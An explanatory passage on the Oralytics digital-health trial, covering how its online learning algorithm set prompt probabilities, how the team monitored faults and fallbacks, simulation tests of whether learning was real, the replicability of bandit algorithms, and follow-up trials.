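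The limits of 0.2 and 0.8 help with the analysis after the trial. To estimate what would happen if everyone always received prompts, an analyst can weight each prompted occasion by one divided by its probability. With a minimum of 0.2, no weight exceeds 5. If some probabilities were as low as 0.01, a few occasions would have weights of 100 and could dominate the result. The limits also keep the algorithm exploring, so it can detect when a previously useless prompt starts to work. However, if a prompt adds 10 seconds, sending it only 80 per cent of the time loses an average of 2 seconds per decision.

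The smooth curve matters most when prompts have little or no effect. Suppose the true effect is zero, and the algorithm estimates a single average effect from 10,000 decisions with the noise level seen in the pilot. The standard error is then about 1.4 seconds. In two-thirds of repeated trials, ordinary posterior sampling would give a probability of sending a prompt between 0.16 and 0.84. More data would not narrow this range, because the estimate and its standard error shrink together. With the smooth curve, the range is about 0.26 to 0.38, and it narrows towards 0.30 as data accumulate. The real algorithm estimates several coefficients, so its probabilities would vary more than this in any particular situation.

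### Checks, fallbacks and faults

An error in the software could leave participants with too many prompts or none, and nobody would be in the room to notice. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, describe how the team watched for such errors. They sorted possible problems into three levels:

- Red problems harm participants' experience or make the data unusable. An example is a participant who receives prompts at every decision for a week.
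- Yellow problems stop the algorithm from learning or from choosing actions properly, for example because sensor data are missing.
- Green problems need only documentation, so that analysts can allow for them later.

The software checked automatically for yellow problems and emailed the team when it found one. The team had built the monitoring system in a hurry, so staff checked for red problems by hand. They also reviewed a dashboard every day.

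Like the cooling plant, Oralytics had fallbacks for when the learning system failed. The researchers specified them before the trial, so using one did not count as changing the treatment. Trella and colleagues list every fault that triggered one:

| Fault | Days | Participants affected each day | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learning service went down | 4 | 23 or 24 | Follow the last schedule saved on the phone |
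| The service could not read its database | 3 | 1, 1 and 5 | Send prompts with probability 0.5 |
| App data were missing or malformed | 8 | 1 | Store the data but leave them out of updates |

These faults affected about 2 per cent of the days participants spent in the trial. Without fallbacks, the team would have had to improvise each time.

The monitoring was less successful with problems outside its automatic checks. Early in the trial, staff noticed that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. The learning algorithm was working, but the program that passed on its schedules had not waited long enough for them, so some participants received blank schedules. The monitoring paper discusses this as a green problem, although it left those participants without prompts. Another engineering fault saved the data of seven participants (9 per cent) incorrectly, and the researchers had to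 leave them out of the analysis. This was a bigger loss than all the faults in the table caused. The team recorded no red problems during the trial, even though its definition of red includes unusable data.

The hand checks may have missed other cases. If every decision leads to a prompt with probability 0.3, chance alone produces a week without prompts 0.7 per cent of the time, or about five times in the trial's 790 participant-weeks, but staff reported no such weeks.

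MiWaves, a related trial with 122 young adults who used cannabis, automated its red checks and ran into different faults. On the first day, the team removed some fraudulent participants without updating the learning algorithm, which then gave one participant a decision meant for another. Later the server ran out of memory and crashed, so the team added low memory to its list of red problems.

### Did the algorithm adapt to anything real?

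The estimated advantage of a prompt can rise steadily over a trial by chance alone. Each estimate includes all earlier data, so lucky early results continue to raise it in later weeks, which can look like learning.

Trella and colleagues tested for this in 16 situations, which combined morning or evening, poor or good recent brushing, few or many recent prompts, and whether the participant had opened the app. They first built a simulator by fitting a model to each of the 72 participants with usable data. For each situation, they then

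1. changed the simulator so that prompts had no effect in that situation,
2. ran the whole trial 500 times with the same learning algorithm, and
3. compared the advantage estimated in the real trial, divided by its posterior standard deviation, with the 500 simulated values at each weekly update.

If the real values move away from the simulated ones, chance is a poor explanation. The researchers highlight three situations:

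| Time | Recent brushing | Recent prompts | Opened app | Estimate in the trial | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 28 seconds | 20% | No | Prompt helps | Unlikely to be chance |
| Morning | 100 seconds | 45% | Yes | Prompt does not help | Unlikely to be chance |
| Morning | 28 seconds | 45% | No | Prompt helps | Could easily be chance |

The test is useful because a curve can look like successful learning even when there is no effect. In the third situation, the curve rose over the trial, but simulated trials without any effect produced very similar curves.

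The first two results also conflict with the prior, which gave prompts a positive expected effect for people who had opened the app. The two situations also differ in time of day, brushing and recent prompts, so the comparison is confounded.

The test gives fairly good evidence that the algorithm learned some real differences between situations. However, a few of the 16 situations may stand out by chance, since at a 5 per cent threshold the expected number would be 0.8 even if prompts never had any effect. The simulator is also based on the same trial data, so the test's reliability depends on how accurate the fitted models are.

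The test also doesn't show how much Oralytics improved brushing. The estimated advantage includes the penalty for too many prompts, so it doesn't measure extra seconds of brushing. Everyone in the trial had the app, so there was no comparison group without it. Because the algorithm sent prompts at random with known probabilities, analysts can estimate a prompt's immediate effect by comparing occasions with and without one. The team had specified this main analysis in advance, but Trella and colleagues leave it to separate work.

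### Would a second trial learn the same policy?

*Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (Zhang, Closser and colleagues, 2024) shows that when an algorithm learns during a trial, repeating the trial with new participants can give a noticeably different answer, however many people take part. Researchers usually expect a large trial to give nearly the same answer when repeated. The paper later appeared in Statistical Science's *Special Issue on Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

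In the simplest example, the algorithm decides twice whether to send each participant a prompt. A prompt has no effect at the first decision and lowers the reward by 0.25 at the second, perhaps because people have grown tired of prompts. The algorithm treats the effect as constant. It first sends prompts to a random half of the participants, then favours whichever action gave the higher average reward.

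Since prompts had no effect at first, the result of that comparison is random. If the algorithm takes the favoured action 95 per cent of the time, the average reward over both decisions is about −0.119 in the half of trials where it favours prompts and about −0.006 in the half where it favours no prompts. Even with 100,000 participants per trial, the results form two separate groups. The average over many repeated trials is −0.0625, but no single trial comes close to it, and researchers normally have only one trial.

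The problem can also arise when effects stay constant over time but the model has the wrong shape. In the second example, the effect of an action depends on a feature x between 0 and 1 and equals 1/3 − 2x + 2x². The action helps at both ends of the range and does harm in the middle. The algorithm fits a straight line to this curve, and the best-fitting line is zero everywhere. Random noise therefore determines which way the fitted line slopes, which in turn determines who gets the action at the second decision. Raising the number of participants from 100,000 to a million hardly reduced the variation between trials.

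Zhang and colleagues call an algorithm replicable if the action probabilities learned in two independent trials become arbitrarily close as the number of participants grows. Rules that jump from one action to another when an estimate crosses zero aren't replicable when the actions are about equally good. Smooth rules, including the one in Oralytics, generally are. Zhang and colleagues prove that common estimates converge to the right value for replicable algorithms, even if the model is wrong. Under further conditions, the errors approach a normal distribution, so analysts can calculate valid confidence intervals.

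In simulations with 1,000 participants and 50 decisions each, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the average reward contained the true value only 23 per cent of the time under a rule that jumps. Under a smooth rule, with a standard error that allows for the learning, the interval contained the true value 95.5 per cent of the time. But the smooth rule earned an average reward of only 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the rule that jumps. Zhang and colleagues leave open how much reward an algorithm has to give up to be replicable.

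In a simulation based on Oralytics pilot data, with 100 participants, the two rules did about equally well. The average score was 94.0 seconds with the smooth rule and 94.1 with the other, and both gave accurate confidence intervals. Smoothness was not needed in this simulation, but there is still a reason to use it, because nobody knows before a trial whether the environment will require it.

The guarantees apply to very large trials in which everyone starts at the same time. Oralytics had 79 participants who joined over several months. Zhang and colleagues expect their results to extend to gradual recruitment but do not prove it.

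### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

Oralytics recorded the probability, policy version and random seed behind each decision so that other researchers could rerun the calculations from the stored data and check what the algorithm did, without repeating the trial. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) draws on Oralytics, MiWaves and HeartSteps, an app that encourages physical activity, to recommend practices for such studies.

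*Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) examines a limitation of the original Oralytics design. Oralytics could decide whether to send a prompt but not when, because its schedule was based on the usual brushing times participants reported at the start. Routines change, so a prompt can arrive too early to help or after the person has already brushed.

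Such drift could also distort the data. Oralytics counts only the first brushing session between one decision and the next. Suppose someone usually brushes at 8 in the morning, so the decision comes at 7. If they now brush at 6, the session falls into the previous evening's period. If they also brushed that evening, the morning session doesn't count, and unless they brush again before the evening decision, their morning score is zero, as if they had skipped brushing.

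The researchers had planned a randomised trial for spring 2025. A directory entry last updated in December 2025, Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence*, lists a start date of January 2026 and an expected completion date of September 2027. The planned enrolment is 230 adults at community dental clinics in California. After two weeks with standard instructions, one group continues with these instructions alone, while the other also gets coaching through the Oralytics app. Both groups use an electronic toothbrush for 19 weeks. According to Veeva's *personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial*, the algorithm now adjusts the timing, frequency and content of the prompts, and the main outcome is the change in how well participants follow the recommended brushing routine.

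Unlike the first trial, this one can show whether the whole package works better than instructions alone. It can't separate the benefit of the algorithm's learning from the benefit of receiving any prompts at all, which would take a third group with the same app and prompts sent at a fixed rate.
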